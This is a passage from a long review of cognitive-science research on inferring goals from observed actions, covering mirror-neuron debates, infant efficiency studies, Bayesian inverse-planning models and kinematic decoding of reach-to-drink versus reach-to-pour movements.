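Hickok reviews several studies of patients with brain injuries, many of whom had limb apraxia, a difficulty with skilled movements that weakness or paralysis does not explain. Across a whole group, patients who performed actions badly also tended to recognise them badly. In one study of 37 patients, the correlation between how well they used objects and how well they recognised mimed uses of them was 0.58 (1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none). In another, of 21 patients with apraxia, the correlation between performing actions and judging gestures was about 0.5.

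But many individual patients did not fit the pattern. Seven of the 21 with apraxia had no difficulty judging gestures. A third study, of 22 patients with damage to the left hemisphere, found no clear relation between using real objects and recognising actions (correlation −0.13). One of these patients used every object correctly but recognised only 20% of the actions. Another recognised every action but scored only 57% for using objects.

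Hickok also questions some of the correlations. Researchers sometimes test how well patients perform gestures by asking them to imitate, so a patient who cannot perceive a gesture properly will do badly on tests of both performance and recognition. The study of 21 patients linked poor recognition to damage in the inferior frontal gyrus, which many researchers regard as the human counterpart of F5. Yet among the patients with poor recognition, the four with the most damage there scored about the same as the three with the least.

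In the forum, Gallese said that exceptional cases need an explanation but cannot override the correlation across the group. Hickok answered that the exceptions made up a third of the patients in a prominent study, so they were hardly occasional. Hickok's argument is stronger. Two abilities can be correlated because they depend on neighboring brain areas that tend to be damaged together, but a patient who has lost one ability and kept the other shows that the second can survive without the first.

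Iacoboni cited patients with inferior frontal damage who had trouble putting pictures of human actions in the right order, but not pictures of physical events such as a falling object. This is evidence that the area contributes to understanding actions. But these patients did not have apraxia, so they too had trouble understanding actions without matching trouble performing them.

The studies of patients have two limitations. First, a patient may be unable to use a hammer because of damage at a late stage of motor control, while the motor programme for hammering remains intact and available for recognising the act. Second, most of the tests asked what act a person was performing or whether they were doing it correctly. These tests show that people can recognise an act without being able to perform it, but they provide little evidence about how people infer its further goal.

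Hickok also draws on a training experiment. When people watch someone move an index finger, a magnetic pulse over their motor cortex produces a larger response in the muscle of their own index finger than it otherwise would. Researchers trained participants to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. After the training, seeing an index finger move enhanced the response in the little finger instead. Hickok argues that the participants presumably still knew which finger they were looking at, so their understanding could not have been based on their motor response.

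Press and colleagues object to the word "presumably", since nobody had tested whether such training affects understanding. They also describe a version in which one group lifted a hand when they saw a foot lift, and a foot when they saw a hand lift. This group responded more to feet in parts of the premotor and parietal cortex where a normally trained group responded more to hands. Press and colleagues conclude that mirror neurons may get their properties from learned associations and still help people to infer goals. That is right, but it only removes an objection and is not evidence that mirror neurons do help.

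Hickok suggests that mirror neurons link what an animal sees to actions that might be useful in response. Most researchers do not think that canonical neurons, which respond to graspable objects, enable the monkey to understand those objects, and Hickok sees no reason to treat mirror neurons differently. Iacoboni replied in the forum that mirror neurons keep firing throughout an action, long after the animal has selected it.

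### Understanding from within

Rizzolatti's group had acknowledged since 2001 that there may be more than one way to understand an action. In the forum, Gallese agreed that people understand what a barking dog is doing without using their motor system. In 2010, Rizzolatti and Corrado Sinigaglia made the narrower claim that mirror neurons provide a particular kind of understanding, "from within".

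Iacoboni used tennis as an example. His mother has never played but has some idea of what Roger Federer is doing when he hits a backhand volley. Iacoboni has played, and can typically predict the ball's speed and direction just before the racket hits it.

Morton Ann Gernsbacher, a psychologist, objected that in brain-imaging studies the supposed mirror areas were more active when people imitated unfamiliar gestures than familiar ones. One might expect the reverse if these areas give people a richer understanding of gestures they have practiced. But unfamiliar gestures are harder to imitate, which could explain the extra activity.

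Hickok accepted that playing tennis helps people predict shots, but argued that it does so by speeding up the visual system, and that watching many shots could have the same effect. Cecilia Heyes, who had helped run the finger-training experiment, noticed that the two sides hardly disagreed about the data. She suspected that they disagreed about what counts as understanding, which no experiment could settle.

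Researchers can test one claim in Iacoboni's example, that players predict a shot better than equally experienced spectators. But that result would support Csibra as much as Iacoboni, because in action reconstruction the motor system's role is prediction. Predicting where the ball will land is also different from knowing why Federer chose to send it there.

### A guess, a prediction and an error

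James Kilner, Karl Friston and Chris Frith proposed the predictive coding account of mirror neurons in 2007. In their account, predictions pass down through several levels of an action, and errors pass back up. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* lists the levels as intentions, goals, kinematics and muscles.

The taxi-or-wasp example from Press and colleagues, who include Kilner, can be taken step by step with some invented details:

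1. The observer sees a taxi approaching and guesses that the person intends to hail it.
2. Someone who wants a taxi needs the driver to notice them. From this intermediate goal, the observer's motor system predicts how the arm will move: it should go up and stay up.
3. The arm jerks sideways past the person's ear. The mismatch between this movement and the predicted one is the prediction error.
4. The error passes back up the levels and makes hailing a less likely explanation. Swatting a wasp predicts a sudden jerk, so the error shrinks when the observer adopts that guess instead.

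The process continues until the error is as small as possible at every level. In terms of Bayes' rule, the context provides the prior, and a small error corresponds to a high likelihood.

This account agrees with the critics that a movement alone doesn't identify an intention. An observer watching Dr Jekyll at work would predict the same movement whether he meant to heal or to hurt, and the prediction error would be the same, so the observer has no reason to abandon the guess that context suggested. The account also gives the motor system a part in the inference, as the defenders claim, because observers use their own motor system to predict the movement and can discover in this way if their first guess is wrong.

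Csibra also allows observers to check a goal in this way, so the two accounts differ mainly in how much the motor system's check contributes. Researchers could test this by disrupting people's motor systems while they watch a movement that contradicts the context. If the check is important, people should be slower to give up their first guess about the goal. When Press and colleagues wrote, it was still unknown whether changing the mirror system affects people's understanding of actions at all.

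If observers use their own motor system to predict a movement, something must stop them from making it. *Reflections on agranular architecture* offers an explanation based on predictive coding. Whether people are acting or observing, the motor system predicts both how the movement should look and how it should feel in the muscles and joints. When people act, the brain gives great weight to any mismatch between the predicted and actual feeling, and the body moves to remove it. When they observe, the brain gives that mismatch little weight, so they stay still.

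### Objects that supply the guess

Action reconstruction and predictive coding both begin with a guess from context, but neither explains in much detail where that guess comes from. Bach, Nicholson and Hudson (2014), in *The affordance-matching hypothesis*, propose that it often comes from objects. People know what a familiar object is for (function knowledge) and how they have to move it for that purpose (manipulation knowledge). A knife is for cutting, which requires moving it back and forth while pressing down. People learn this to use objects themselves, and the hypothesis is that they also apply it to others.

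Because the two kinds of knowledge are linked, an observer can start from either. Someone who sees an angry man with a gun may infer that he wants to shoot, and so expect him to raise his arm and point the gun. An observer who doesn't know his mood can infer from the raised arm that he is about to shoot. Without the gun, the same movement could serve many different goals.

Observers can also use objects to tell apart actions that look alike. Putting a credit card into a cash machine takes virtually the same movement as putting a train ticket into a ticket machine. In other cases, one object has several uses, and observers need the movement to tell which is intended. A fork can spear a carrot or mash it, and the way someone holds the fork may show which they mean to do.

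In one experiment, Bach and colleagues asked people whether two objects could be used together, such as a screwdriver and a slotted screw. Participants were supposed to ignore the tool's angle. A wrong angle slowed them down when the pair suggested a goal, but made no difference when it did not, even if the objects would have fitted together, as a screwdriver and a keyhole would. People therefore seem to check how someone is using a tool only after the objects have suggested a purpose, which is the order Csibra proposes. But the participants were judging whether objects go together, which is easier than judging what someone intends to do with them.

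Bach and colleagues also make a prediction about mirror neurons that nobody had tested. A neuron for precision grips should fire most strongly when the monkey sees that grip directed at a small object, which requires it. If the neuron only matched the observed movement, the object's size should not matter. The Parma group had reported in 1996 that some mirror neurons responded only to objects of a certain size, but they did not report whether that size suited the grip.

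Knowing what an object is for is not always enough to infer an agent's goal. Jekyll and Hyde use the same scalpel for different ends, and a teacup has the same function before and after tea. Bach and colleagues accept that observers also need cues such as the agent's gaze and facial expression. Observers who have never seen an object or anything like it also have no knowledge of its function to use.

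## Inferring goals from efficient action under constraints, 1995 to 2026

An observer who knows nothing about the objects in a scene can still learn about an agent's goal from the route it takes. If a man walks round three sides of a fenced field to get to a shed, the fence explains the detour, and he probably just wants to reach the shed. If he takes the same route when there is no fence, he may want something else along the way.

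This reasoning assumes that agents pursue their goals by roughly the most efficient means their situation allows. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra call this assumption the principle of rational action. They began testing whether infants use it in the 1990s, well before Csibra proposed action reconstruction. Cognitive scientists later built a mathematical model on the same assumption.

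### A jump over nothing

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a rectangle and touched a large circle on the other side. Once the infants had seen this often enough to lose interest, the researchers removed the rectangle and showed them two new events. In one, the small circle made the same jump, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

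The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was the more familiar movement, and the straight path did not revive their interest. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect, so these infants seem to have expected the circle to go straight once nothing was in its way.

A second group had first seen the same jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. As Gergely explains in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, these infants then looked equally long at both events. Both groups had watched the same movement end in the same place, and only the constraint differed, so the first group's expectation cannot have come from the movement alone.

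The infants had no obvious motor programme to match to the small circle's movement, as with the animated shapes that Jacob and Jeannerod cite. But the experiment concerned only an immediate goal, touching the large circle, which the infants had seen the small circle achieve every time. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) cites evidence that 9-month-olds, too, can interpret such animations.

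The psychologist Paul Harris raised a simpler explanation, that infants have no wider notion of efficiency and only expect agents to take the shortest path. Gergely describes an experiment that set distance against effort. Twelve-month-olds watched a rectangle wriggle like a worm through a gap in a wall to reach a circle. Sometimes the gap was so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze through. The researchers then added a wider gap further along the wall, which offered a longer but easier route. Infants looked longer when the rectangle squeezed through the narrow gap than when it took the detour, so they apparently expected it to save effort even if it had to travel further.

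Another group had seen the rectangle squeeze through the narrow gap when it could have gone round the end of the wall. These infants showed the opposite pattern. Gergely suggests they may have decided that this rectangle always takes the shortest path, or that it had a good reason they couldn't see. Either way, the agent's past behaviour changed what the infants expected. An observer who assumes that agents are efficient still has to work out what a particular agent is trying to minimize.

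### Hidden goals and hidden obstacles

According to Gergely and Csibra, infants represent a goal-directed action as a relation between the action, the goal and the constraints of the situation. They call this the teleological stance and don't think it requires infants to attribute beliefs or desires. Infants who understand the relation should be able to work out any one of the three from the other two. In the jump experiment, infants used the goal and the constraints to predict the action.

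In *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, Csibra, Bíró and colleagues (2003) tested the other two inferences. In the first experiment, a large ball followed a small one across the screen. The small ball went through a narrow opening, the large ball had to go round, and both moved out of view before the apparent chase ended. The researchers then revealed the ending, which had two versions. In one, the small ball stopped and the large one turned and caught it. In the other, the large ball carried on past. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the large ball went past, as they would if they had inferred that it was trying to catch the small one.

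The infants might also have looked longer because the passing event was more interesting. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, repeated the experiment with new animations and controlled for the total amount of motion in the two endings. They also showed some infants the same endings after a beginning that was not a chase. Their replication supports the original result.

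In the second experiment by Csibra and colleagues, the small circle jumped on its way to the large one, but a screen hid the area beneath the jump. When the researchers lifted the screen, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was no obstacle behind it. The infants seem to have used the movement and the goal to infer that an obstacle was there.

These infants used the movement to learn about its context, whereas observers normally rely on context to interpret a movement. The infants' inference seems to be the harder one, since the ability to infer unseen parts of a scene reportedly changes between 9 and 12 months.

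### The lamp and the blanket

In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff published a study in which an adult switched on a light box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, 67% of the 14-month-olds who had watched her did the same, compared with none of the infants in a group that had not seen her.

This is puzzling if infants care about efficiency, because pressing the box by hand is easier. Gergely and two colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in 2002, but had the adult pretend to be cold and wrap herself in a blanket. For some infants she held the blanket closed with both hands, and for others she laid her hands on the table. Later, 69% of infants (9 of 13) used their heads if her hands had been free, compared with 21% (3 of 14) if her hands had been occupied. Every infant also pressed the box by hand at some point.

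In Gergely's view, infants who saw that the adult's hands were free reasoned that she must have had a good reason to use her head, and tried it themselves. If her hands were busy holding the blanket, that explained the odd movement, and the infants had no need to copy it because their own hands were free. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe suggest instead, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, that when an agent persistently uses an inefficient means for no visible reason, the observer infers that the means is part of the goal. In this case, the infants would infer that the adult wanted to switch on the light with her head. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict that infants will copy her when her hands are free.

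Other researchers obtained the same pattern with 12-month-olds, using a toy animal that took an unusual route either because a barrier forced it to or for no visible reason. But a third explanation attributes the lamp result to distraction, without reference to reasons. An adult clutching a blanket around herself is an unusual sight, and infants looking at the blanket may have paid less attention to her head. The Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, a German research organisation, announced that a replication study had traced the difference to this distraction. When the researchers changed how eye-catching the surroundings were in the two conditions, the results were the opposite of what Gergely's account predicts.

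That is a serious problem for the lamp experiment, which was also small. It is less serious for the jump experiments, because distraction does not obviously explain why infants would look longer at a familiar jump only if the jump had previously cleared an obstacle.

Marcel Brass and colleagues, including Gergely, used a similar contrast in a 2007 brain-imaging study of adults. Participants watched someone operate a light switch with a knee, which looks sensible if the person's hands are full but odd if they are free. The odd version produced more activity in the superior temporal sulcus and part of the medial frontal cortex, areas that researchers associate with interpreting behaviour and that do not seem to have mirror properties. The mirror areas showed no reliable difference.

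Brass and colleagues concluded that people understand novel actions mainly by inference rather than motor simulation. Their results fit that conclusion and contrast with those of Iacoboni's group, who found that a frontal area's response to a grasp depended on the state of the tea table. But the extra activity might reflect surprise as well as a search for reasons. Finding no difference in the mirror areas is also weaker evidence than finding one would be, since fMRI can miss differences between groups of neurons in the same place.

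### Inverse planning

The principle of rational action identifies the best action for a given goal, but not how strongly a slightly worse action counts against that goal. Gergely and Csibra describe the inference almost as a deduction, in which an action either is or is not an efficient means to an end. People who are unsure about a goal need to weigh the evidence by degree. Baker and colleagues capture this by modeling how an agent with a given goal would plan, then using Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the action. They call this inverse planning.

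They treat the agent's situation as a Markov decision problem, a standard way to describe a series of choices. In their mazes, a state consists of the positions of the agent, the walls and the possible goals. The agent can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares that a wall doesn't block. Staying still or moving up, down, left or right carries a penalty of 1. Moving diagonally carries a penalty of √2 (about 1.41), the distance between the centres of the two squares. The penalties stop when the agent reaches its goal.

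For each possible goal, the model assigns a value, Q, to every action in every state:

Q(state, action) = −(cost of the action + expected cost of the rest of the route)

A computer can find the expected costs by starting with a guess for each square and repeatedly updating each guess using those of the neighbouring squares until the values settle. An action that leads towards the goal has a Q closer to zero than one that leads away.

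A perfectly efficient agent would always take the action with the highest Q. Real agents do not, so Baker and colleagues use the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without making the others impossible:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(β × Q(state, action)) ÷ normaliser

The term exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The normaliser is the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions, and dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses well, from moving at random when β is zero to almost always taking the best action when β is high.

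The observer multiplies the probabilities of the agent's steps under one goal to get the likelihood of its path, does the same for the other goals, and applies Bayes' rule. To predict what the agent will do next, the observer calculates the probability of each future path under each goal, then averages across goals, weighting each by its updated probability. If someone builds a wall across the usual route, the observer only has to recalculate how much effort the routes take.

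### A wall across the corridor

An agent in the middle of a corridor can step left or right. Goal A is to the left and goal B is to the right, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be the agent's goal. The agent steps right.

Stepping right adds no extra steps if the agent is heading for B, but adds two if it is heading for A, one to go right and one to come back. Only the extra steps matter, because steps common to both actions cancel out in the softmax rule. With β at 1, an action with no extra steps gets a weight of 1, and one with two extra steps gets exp(−2), about 0.135. The weights sum to 1.135 for either goal. An agent heading for B would therefore step right with a probability of 1 ÷ 1.135, or 88%, and one heading for A with a probability of 0.135 ÷ 1.135, or 12%. Since the priors are equal, the probability that the goal is A is now 12%.

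Now suppose a wall blocks the corridor just beyond the first square on the left, so the agent can reach A only by going right and around. Stepping left leads to a dead end and adds two steps whichever goal the agent has. Stepping right begins the shortest route to either goal, so it has a probability of 88% under both. The movement and the priors are the same as before, but the movement no longer provides any information about the goal, so the probability of A is now 50%.

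β determines how much each step changes the observer's estimate of the goal. Without the wall, the probability of A would be 27% if β were 0.5 and 2% if it were 2. With β at 1, a second step to the right would also lower it to 2%, because the likelihood ratios from the two steps multiply.

The normalisers can differ between goals. In a different layout, both directions might lead to B equally quickly, while A still required a step to the right. Someone heading for B would then go right 50% of the time, and someone heading for A would do so 88% of the time. A step to the right would make A the more likely goal, with a probability of 64%, even though it is also an optimal first step towards B.

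### How well the model fits people

Baker and colleagues tested the model by showing adults animated mazes, which they introduced as films of intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, 16 participants rated three marked goals while a dot was still moving towards one of them on a grid of 17 by 9 squares. The researchers varied the dot's path, the position of one goal and whether the wall across the grid had a gap in it.

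As the corridor example predicts, people who saw an agent go around the wall thought B was less likely to be its goal when the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B than when the wall was solid. They were taking account of a route the agent had not used.

The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning. In the simplest, the agent has one goal throughout. In the second, it can change its goal, and in the third, it can have a subgoal on the way. They also tested a simple rule, that the agent is heading for whatever it has just moved towards. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the agent had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same agent and judged which of two new paths it would take. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's judgements.

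| What people judged | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Subgoal possible | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Next path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The simple rule came close to the correlation of 0.97 in the first experiment, because on most paths the agent's latest move points to the same goal as the path as a whole. In the important trials, an agent went round a wall with a gap and then made a move that suited goals A and B equally well. Under the simple rule, A and B are about equally likely at that point, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, which suggests that they were using the earlier part of the path.

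In the third experiment, people inferred a subgoal when an agent repeatedly went out of its way to pass through the same unmarked square. They became more confident with each new path, especially when the detour was long. If a wall explained the detour, they did not infer a subgoal. This matches what infants seem to do when they see a jump with and without an obstacle. An earlier version of the model by Baker and colleagues broadly reproduces the infants' results. After a curved path with no obstacle, it favours a goal that includes passing through a certain point, so it predicts no strong preference between the curved and straight paths in the test.

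No single version of the model fitted people's judgements best in all three experiments. The researchers also estimated β separately for each experiment, and its value in the best-fitting version was 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. They argue that people adapt to the behaviour they see. In support, they calculated how probable each version made all the paths in an experiment, without using anyone's judgements. The version that made the paths most probable was always the one that best fitted people's judgements. This is a reasonable defence, but fixing the parameters in advance would have been a harder test. The researchers also gave participants help that everyday observers lack, by telling them that the dots were intelligent agents and, in the first two experiments, marking the possible goals with letters.

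The fit does not show how people make these judgements. Baker and colleagues point out that observers might have a theory of how rational agents behave, or might run their own planning process in reverse. The second possibility is a kind of simulation, but it differs from direct matching because the observer would reuse the ability to plan a route and would not need a motor programme for the movement they see.

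### Agents who cannot see everything

The 2009 model assumes that the agent knows the whole maze. Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger and two of Baker's 2009 coauthors dropped this assumption in 2017. In their extended model, the observer infers what the agent wants, believes and can see.

In their main example, a hungry student can see a Korean food truck but not the parking space behind a building. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that the student most wanted a third truck, which sells Mexican food and is absent from the scene, and thought it might be behind the building. A student who preferred Korean food would have stopped at the Korean truck the first time, and one who preferred Lebanese food would have stayed behind the building. An observer who considered only the student's destination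 would instead conclude that Korean food was the favourite.

The calculation now covers combinations of goals and beliefs:

P(goal, belief | path) ∝ P(path | goal, belief) × P(goal) × P(belief | what the agent could see)

The softmax rule is the same, but the agent plans its route using its beliefs about the world. A detour to look round a corner can be efficient for someone who doesn't know what is there, though it would be wasteful for someone who knew the whole scene.

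An agent's path can also be evidence about the world if the agent knows more than the observer. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) based a treasure hunt on this idea in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*. The first player needed an amulet to pass a barrier but did not know which of several wizards had it. A second player knew which wizard had it, but the first player did not know the second player's goal. At each step, the first player could pay a small amount to watch the second player move or pay more to move.

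On one map, people watched for an average of 2.9 steps, by which time the second player had turned towards one of the wizards. When the researchers added two more wizards to the same map, people watched for 7.0 steps, because more of the path was compatible with several wizards. Across all the maps, the number of steps people watched correlated at 0.83 with the predictions of a model that infers the second player's goal and beliefs and weighs the benefits and drawbacks of watching. Models without one or both of these abilities fitted less well. Players seem to have used the other player's path to work out where the amulet was, much as the infants treated the jump as a sign of an obstacle behind the screen.

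### Agents who make mistakes

A softmax agent calculates the value of every action correctly but sometimes fails to take the best one. People more often fail because they did not think far enough ahead, and this leaves different evidence in their actions.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which an agent has to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once. In one animation, the agent uses its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. As soon as it opened the first door, people recognised that it wanted the red gem, even though they could see that it would never get there. At that moment, the softmax model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, which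 needed no key, because an agent that had planned the whole route to the red gem would be unlikely to waste the key.

Lowering β in the softmax model makes mistakes count less against a goal, but it also makes every sensible move weaker evidence for that goal. Alanqary and colleagues instead model an agent that plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries them out and then plans again. The agent can also make slips, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. In their second experiment, an agent that meant to spell "cower" with lettered blocks built "cwoer". People identified the word once all its letters were in the stack, while the softmax model gave "cower" and "power" equal probability until the agent corrected the spelling.

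The full model's judgements correlated at 0.88 with those of 18 people in the gem puzzle and at 0.89 with those of 27 people in the spelling task. But simpler models did slightly better in the gem puzzle when the agent's only mistakes were slips, and the softmax model worked well for short-sighted plans in the spelling task, perhaps because the agent had to undo only one or two moves. The researchers also fitted each model's parameters to people's answers separately for every animation, which makes high correlations easier to obtain. The stuck agent is more convincing evidence than the correlations, because the softmax model's judgements moved in the wrong direction just as people became sure.

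Allowing for mistakes makes goal inference more realistic, but it also means that more explanations fit the same action. An agent that walks away from A may not want A, or may want it and have planned badly. Observers can distinguish these cases only if they know something about how the agent plans. The same problem arises in research on learning an agent's rewards.

### When no known goal fits

Inverse planning needs a list of candidate goals, and an observer may see an act that makes little sense under any of them. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (Uchiyama, 2026) gives the example of an observer who has never heard of a postal service and sees someone push an envelope into a metal box and walk away. Searching through the person's possible beliefs and desires will not help, because the observer lacks a fact about the world, namely that another person will collect the envelope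 and deliver it.

Uchiyama proposes that people treat this failure as a clue. They stop searching for a hidden mental state and imagine hidden ways the environment might work that would give the act a purpose. Uchiyama calls this ability theory of environment, by analogy with theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Uchiyama distinguishes four kinds of goal inference, depending on whether observers look beyond the goals they already know and whether they imagine situations that might not be real.

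| | Within known goals | Beyond known goals |
|---|---|---|
| Without imagining other possibilities | Goal attribution | Imitation, which makes the act itself the goal |
| By imagining other possibilities | Theory of mind | Theory of environment |

The aim is to explain why people are so inventive. Trying new movements at random takes effort and is risky, so an animal benefits from keeping to a small repertoire. But if other people keep doing things that seem pointless, the surroundings probably offer more opportunities than the observer has discovered, which makes exploring more worthwhile. The observer then has to test the imagined possibilities by acting, because thinking alone will not reveal what effects the actions have.

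Uchiyama offers no experiment or working model, and the first step especially needs one. An observer can't tell from Bayes' rule alone that something is missing, because the rule scales the probabilities of the known goals to add up to 1 however badly they all fit. The observer would have to notice, before scaling, that the act was improbable under every known goal. Even then, the cause might be a mistake or a strange belief rather than an unknown fact about the world. The infants inferred an obstacle behind the screen, and the players worked out which wizard had the amulet, from someone else's behaviour, but they already knew about obstacles and amulets.

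The lamp experiment would be a closer match if Gergely's interpretation were right. Under that interpretation, infants who saw an adult use her head when her hands were free supposed that the lamp had some property they didn't know about, and used their own heads to find out what it was. A version of the experiment that ruled out distraction could test this by measuring whether infants who see the unexplained act also explore the lamp in other ways, as Uchiyama's proposal predicts, or only copy the adult.

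## How much a movement reveals and how people weigh it against context, 2008 to 2026

When someone moves through a maze, an observer can count how many extra steps the path would involve for each possible goal. A reach for a bottle is harder to judge, because the hand follows much the same route whether the person is going to drink or pour. Any evidence about the goal lies in small differences in the hand's height, speed and grip.

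Cristina Becchio, Andrea Cavallo, Caterina Ansuini and their colleagues in Italy have spent years measuring such differences. They argue that people adapt a grasp to what they intend to do next, so grasps made for different purposes differ even before people lift the object. If they are right, Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde would seldom move identically. But an observer also has to notice the difference and decide how much weight to give it against the rest of the scene.

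### Drinking and pouring

Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, recorded 17 people reaching for a glass bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. They tracked markers on each hand and used the positions to calculate 16 features, such as wrist height, at ten points between the start of the reach and the moment the fingers closed on the bottle.

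They measured encoding with a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features and labels a movement "drink" or "pour" depending on which side of a cut-off the sum falls. To check that the classifier had not just memorised the data, they left out one item at a time, fitted it to the rest and tested it on the missing item. It classified 92.3% of the movements correctly.

That is impressive, but the classifier had probably already learned from other reaches by the same person, which someone watching a stranger can't do. The full set contained 512 reaches, or about 30 per person.

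Measuring readout requires a different classifier, fitted to the observers' answers instead of the actors' real intentions. It identifies the features that predict what people will answer, right or wrong. Cavallo and colleagues showed 18 new participants 100 of the reaches, chosen for being close to the average for drinking or for pouring. Each clip stopped as the fingers touched the bottle. Participants scored 0.608, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that, to the observer, a randomly chosen reach to pour looks more like pouring than a randomly chosen reach to drink does.

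The researchers then fitted a decision tree to 4,982 of the answers, about 70% of the total. The height of the wrist late in the reach mattered most. People tended to answer "pour" if the wrist was less than about 14 centimetres above the table at that point, and "drink" if it was higher. The angle of the hand and the sideways path of the wrist also mattered. The tree correctly predicted 60% of the answers held back for testing.

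In the second experiment, another 17 people watched 256 reaches, including the 100 from the first. They were right 51.9% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. For the third experiment, the researchers used the tree to pick 100 new reaches that it predicted people would judge correctly. A new group got 67.7% right.

The third experiment confirms that the tree captures what observers look for. It is weaker evidence about everyday grasps, because the researchers had picked reaches for which the observers' rule of thumb gave the right answer. The rule must fail for many other reaches, such as when people keep their wrist low before drinking, because its successes and failures nearly cancelled out across the whole set.

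If a judge is right 67.7% of the time for both goals, the judge's answer has a likelihood ratio of 67.7 ÷ 32.3, or about 2.1. When context makes drinking only 20% likely, as at the messy table, and the judge answers "drink", Bayes' rule raises the probability of drinking to about 34%.

| Judge | Correct answers | Likelihood ratio | Probability of drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 92.3% | 12 | 75% |
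| People, most readable reaches | 67.7% | 2.1 | 34% |
| People, all 256 reaches | 51.9% | 1.1 | 21% |

A judge's reading of a movement has to be right more than 80% of the time to outweigh a context that favours the other goal by four to one. The classifier was that accurate, but the observers were not, even for reaches selected to suit them.

Cavallo and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about the chains of motor acts that Fogassi's group proposed, suggesting that the kinematics of a grasp, and not only its context, could select the drinking or the pouring chain in an observer's brain. If so, parietal mirror neurons should distinguish the two grasps even without context, which researchers can test by recording from single neurons. For human observers, the kinematic differences between the grasps could help to select a chain, but they are too weak to do so reliably on their own.

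*Doing It Your Way* reports that people's intentions are harder to judge from some individual movement styles than from others. Observers also differ. Stapel, Hunnius and Bekkering (2012), in *Online prediction of others' actions*, cite a 2008 experiment in which people watched the beginning of a basketball shot and predicted whether it would go in. Professional players were more accurate than novices and needed to see less of the movement. The experiment tested prediction of an outcome rather than an intention, since every player wants the ball to go in, but it suggests that practice helps people read movement.

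People may also use a movement without deliberately judging it. *Kinematic priming of action predictions* reports that information about intention in a movement primes people's predictions of the next act. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people access the information rapidly and implicitly.

### Intentions in brain activity

Koul, Cavallo and colleagues (2018), in *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, looked for the same information in the brain. They used the decision tree to select 90 readable reaches and showed clips of them, with no useful context, to people in an fMRI scanner. Average activity did not differ between reaches to drink and reaches to pour in any region, so the researchers trained a classifier on finer patterns of activity from 19 people and tested it on the twentieth, repeating this for each person.

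The classifier identified the intention 78% of the time from activity in the inferior parietal lobule, where the Parma group had found neurons that distinguish eating from placing. It was right 73% of the time from the neighbouring superior parietal lobule and 68% from the inferior frontal gyrus. Koul and colleagues conclude that these regions, which many researchers regard as part of the human mirror system, represent intentions through subtle differences in movement.

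But the classifier also reached 78% from the left calcarine sulcus, part of the early visual cortex, as one would expect if a high wrist just looks different from a low one. A classifier can use any difference between two sets of clips, so its success does not show that a region represents the goal. The figures are also imprecise, because each person contributed only two averaged patterns, or 40 in all. A score of 78% therefore means about 31 correct, and one visual area scored only 30%.

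Participants correctly identified drinking 74% of the time and pouring 73%, but they answered after seeing five clips in a row with the same intention. The decision tree predicted about 70% accuracy for a single clip. If the five clips had provided independent evidence, choosing the intention that the majority of them suggested would have raised accuracy to 84%. Either participants did not combine evidence across the clips, or the clips in a series tended to mislead them in the same way.

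### Disrupting the parietal lobe

Researchers can test whether a brain region contributes to a judgement by disrupting it. Patri, Cavallo and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Disruption of the Inferior Parietal Lobule*, used 40 seconds of magnetic pulses, which temporarily reduce the excitability of the brain tissue beneath the coil. On separate days, 16 participants received pulses over the left inferior parietal lobule, pulses over the left inferior frontal gyrus, or none. They then watched pairs of reaches, one to drink and one to pour, and picked the one that matched a given intention.

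Without pulses, participants judged intention correctly about 57% of the time. They did about as well after frontal pulses, but no better than chance after parietal pulses. Another 19 people saw the same pairs and judged which one showed the wrist rising higher. They were right about 82% of the time without pulses, and neither kind of stimulation made a reliable difference. Because the wrist task was easier, Patri and colleagues also compared its hardest trials with the easiest trials of the intention task. Parietal pulses still affected only judgements of intention.

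They then examined how the parietal pulses had changed people's judgements. They described each pair of reaches with 64 numbers (16 features in each of four periods) and fitted two models of the same form:

P("drink" came first) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₆₄x₆₄)))

Each x is a feature and each b is its weight. A positive weight means higher values of the feature make "drink first" more likely. "Drink first" is the true order of the clips in the encoding model and the participant's answer in the readout model. If a high wrist in the first clip indicates drinking and the participant treats it that way, the feature's weights in the two models have the same sign, and Patri and colleagues call them aligned.

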